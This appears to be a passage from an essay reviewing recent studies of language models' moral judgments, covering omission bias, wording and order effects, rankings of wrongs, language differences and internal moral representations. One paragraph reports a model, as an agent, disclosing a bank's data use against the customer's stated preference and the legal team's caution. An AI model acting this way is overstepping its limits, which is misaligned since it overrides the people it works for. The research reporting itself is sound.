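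Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test from 218 pairs of stories. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it lying in the road in pain. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver to decide, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Lee and colleagues count answering "no" both times as omission bias, since the deer is left alive in the first version and killed in the second.

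| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model refused both times in a smaller share of cases. These rates may not apply to the best current models, because all eight models tested are small or old by comparison.

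The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues selected the stories. They had a language model answer 657 pairs as a utilitarian, a Kantian and supporters of three other moral theories, and kept only the pairs on which at least two of these roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Double refusals averaged about 30% on the selected pairs and 12% on a sample of the rest.

A double refusal could reflect either a principle or a bias. Someone who holds the single principle that people must not bring about a death but need not prevent one would answer "no" both times. A model with no principle, only the habit of saying "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, would give the same answers, because "no" always means doing nothing in this test. A double refusal is therefore not evidence that a model matches people's verdicts or that it has a system of principles. To tell the two explanations apart,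 each story would need a version in which "yes" means doing nothing.

Lee and colleagues also varied the instructions. When models had to state a relevant moral principle and then apply it, they refused both times less often, on average, but said "yes" both times more often. Asking them to argue against their first answer increased double refusals. These effects are useful to developers, but they are weak evidence about operative principles, since Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude verdicts reached in this way.

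### The same story in other words

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgments could depend on changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A person's moral principles should not depend on such labels. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine more recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model played an agent in three situations. It had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for a legal review, whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to tell a bank customer directly how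 the bank used personal data.

The researchers wrote every situation in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts. They also varied the stakes over five levels, for example from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a school. They tested each model 100 times on each of the 25 combinations of wording and stakes.

Rewording changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points at one level of stakes. The largest change was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and more than 50 points for every other model except Mistral Large.

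But the choices were not random. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation, how often the model acted stayed roughly level or moved fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it added almost nothing to the bill, and 2% of the time when it would have taken half the customer's pension.

In further runs, the researchers added facts that made one choice better for everyone and gave the agent permission to make it. GPT-5.4 always made that choice in the bank situation, although its answers to the ambiguous version were unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, almost always disclosed how the bank used data, and sometimes did so even after the customer had asked to read the policy online and the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors.

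Libert and colleagues think two explanations fit these results. A model may have a consistent policy that the wording partly hides, or it may have no policy beyond its reactions to particular wordings. Anyone who dismisses shifts in a model's answers as performance errors needs independent evidence of what caused them, just as they would for people whose verdicts depend on the order of two trolley cases.

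The models' answers changed in an orderly way with the stakes, which gives some support to the idea that an underlying system produces them. The answers also changed with the wording, so a single answer is poor evidence of what that system contains. The experiment included no people, so it cannot show whether models are less stable than humans. It also measured what an agent does when it has instructions, rather than how it judges someone else's act, and people often do things they would condemn in others.

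### Ranking wrongs

A model's moral judgments are *transitive* if, whenever it judges one act worse than a second and the second worse than a third, it also judges the first worse than the third. Its judgments would not be transitive if it judged betraying a friend worse than insulting a parent, insulting a parent worse than desecrating a temple, and desecrating a temple worse than betraying a friend. No ranking of the three acts from least to most wrong fits all three judgments.

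In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the moral judgments of GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast for transitivity. They used seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, and violations of sanctity. These come from moral foundations theory, which holds that human morality has several distinct basic concerns. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the models had to say which situation was morally worse. The researchers did this with six sets of situations, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 judgments for each model, or 60 sets in all.

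The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model. In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking fitted all the judgments when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half of the time. When it had to do so at least 90% of the time, only 8 sets passed. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. The researchers also considered whether a model might switch between several rankings, as a person might in different moods, but this fitted only 13 sets.

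The models' answers clearly had some structure, because passing even the easier test in 36 sets is far better than chance. Of the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs, only 7! = 5,040, or about one in 416, fit a ranking.

However, this structure may not have come from moral judgment. Swapping the order of the situations within each pair changed the ranking, or the way the judgments failed to form one, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. A model that tended to pick whichever situation came first could produce a consistent ranking if the pairs always listed the wrongs in the same sequence, and swapping the order would reverse that ranking.

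Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's results across its 12 sets, which hid the differences between sets. On these averages, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study had ranked these two the same way. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The averages suggest that the models' verdicts match those people report, though the match might reflect the choice of examples, since people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts in every set. Only GPT-5.2's results give much support to the idea that the model has an underlying ranking.

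Some changes of ranking would be compatible with moral principles. Ross thought that the weight of a duty depends on the circumstances, so a person might rank severe wrongs differently from mild ones. The order of the sentences is not such a circumstance. But order also affects people's moral judgments, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether it affects models more. They had to turn off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

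### The same question in different languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make similar moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They tested 13 models that anyone can download, with 2 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): three versions of Llama 3, four of Qwen3.5, four of Gemma 4, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 32B. They used four sets of moral questions, one of which, UniMoral, had verdicts from speakers of each language.

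On UniMoral, the models matched people best in English, with a score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On questions written and labelled in China, they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51.

At least for these models, most of which are small, the match with reported verdicts is much weaker outside English. If the models had learned the morality of each community, they should have matched Hindi speakers about as well as English speakers. They might instead apply one moral system everywhere and read Hindi less well, but the scores alone cannot show this.

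The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to classify Qwen3.5 27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were more common. This is almost the reverse of the Moral Sense Test, in which people often agreed on a verdict but struggled to explain it. It suggests that the reasons in the model's explanations do not determine its verdicts, though two people can also both appeal to consequences and disagree about what the consequences will be. The explanations were mostly not copied from the training data, since only about 3% of the text the researchers traced matched it word for word.

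Powdthavee (2026) asks in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* why verdicts might differ between languages. People who live with corrupt officials may think differently about paying a bribe, and the text in their language that models are trained on may reflect that experience. Powdthavee tested six frontier models in nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers mostly live under reliable institutions, to Bengali.

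Questions in the first study described the institutional setting openly, such as whether it was acceptable to make an informal payment to a government official for a permit. Across 48,128 ratings, verdicts differed no more between languages on these questions than on questions about private life. In the second study, some stories left the state of the institutions unclear. Verdicts on these stories varied more between languages than verdicts on private matters did (p = .007). The main prediction was that they would also vary more than verdicts on stories that described the institutions openly, but that difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .086). Differences in verdicts also did not reliably follow differences in the quality of institutions, although they seemed to when Powdthavee left out Chinese.

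If the effect is real, it could occur in a model with a single set of principles. The model might represent officials as honest when the text is in Danish and corrupt when it is in Bengali, then apply the same rule to both. In Mikhail's terms, the difference would lie in the unstated details the model adds to the story, not in its deontic rules. Another explanation, suggested by Powdthavee, is that open mention of corruption triggers uniform answers that developers have trained into the models. The data are too weak to distinguish between these explanations, so they support neither a match with each community's verdicts nor a common system of principles.

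### Moral concepts inside the models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in the internal activity of 14 models. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half had been trained only to predict text, and the others were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions.

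A model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers. To find the pattern for loyalty, for example, the researchers averaged these numbers over stories about disloyalty and subtracted the average for other stories. The difference is called a *direction*, and a text scores high on it if the model's numbers for that text resemble those that disloyalty produced. The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that they had not used to find them and that people had labelled by moral concern.

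In all seven models trained only to predict text, each of the five directions distinguished posts with the relevant concern from posts without it better than chance. The separation was far from complete, with a typical gap of 0.16 to 0.71 on a standardised scale. Further training altered directions that already existed. For example, it strengthened care in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B.

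The researchers also added each direction to a model's activity while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's endorsement of the matching values rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted more. This shows that the directions affect answers, which a correlation alone could not show.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models have structured moral concepts and are not merely imitating moral language. This is evidence of some internal system, but not of principles like Mikhail's, because a model could recognise that Frank's story concerns physical harm and still have no rule about whether he may push the man.

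Even the claim about concepts needs controls, because an apparent moral component may respond only to certain words. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines this problem in 14 models. It uses pairs of prompts that end in "is morally", so that the model's next word gives a verdict. Some prompts are about moral matters, while others are about prudence, etiquette, beauty or what to believe. If a component responds equally to all of these, it may track the phrase "is morally", or evaluation in general, rather than morality. The paper also warns that components look more important than they are when researchers measure them on the same examples they used to find them. Yu and colleagues avoided this by testing their directions on separate posts.

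### Tests of moral competence

All these problems bear on the tests that Julia Haas, Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere called for in *Nature* in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists the three difficulties they identify. The *facsimile problem* is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training text without doing any reasoning itself. *Moral multidimensionality* means that a good judgment depends on many considerations. *Pluralism* is that people and cultures disagree, while a single model can answer from many incompatible points of view.

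To deal with the facsimile problem, they want cases that no model has encountered before. One such case involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, according to UAB Reporter. A model that relied on resemblance might confuse it with ordinary incest. They also want testers to present each case in several wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when choosing from a list and when writing a short reply. To address multidimensionality, they recommend varying both relevant and irrelevant features, because only the relevant ones should affect the verdict. Pluralism may require separate tests for different cultures, developed with help from people around the world.

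Haas and colleagues borrow the terms "competence" and "performance" from Chomsky but change their meanings. They use *moral performance* to mean giving morally appropriate answers, so a model that gives bad answers has failed at it, whereas performance in Chomsky's sense includes people's mistakes. Their definition of competence, unlike Mikhail's, also includes a moral standard, so researchers must decide which answers are appropriate and which reasons are relevant before they can test for it.

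Mikhail's I-morality belongs to one person. But according to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues think that a competent model with many users should be able to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Such a model might contain many moral grammars, or it might have no moral grammar of its own.

*Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, tested whether language models can pick out morally relevant considerations. The six models generally did better than ordinary people on standard moral stories, but several did worse than people when the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Maria had the same difficulty with the two-page version of Ned's story, and a theorist would attribute her mistake to performance in Chomsky's sense. The results on the standard stories therefore support a match with people's judgments, but the failures leave open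 whether the models lack the moral principles or only miss the relevant facts.

Such tests are also difficult to mark. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, want evaluators to consider the quality and consistency of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, but reading thousands of explanations takes a long time. Researchers often have another language model do the marking, which *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares to letting students mark each other's homework. It proposes checking whether a model identifies the same moral features in a story after changes that should make no moral difference, so that no one has to supply the right answers.

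Testers still have to decide which changes to a case should make no difference to a model's judgment. Most people think it is worse to push a man off a footbridge with a pole than to drop him through a trapdoor. A tester who considers bodily force irrelevant would mark a model down for drawing that distinction, even if the model had learned exactly the system people use to judge such cases.
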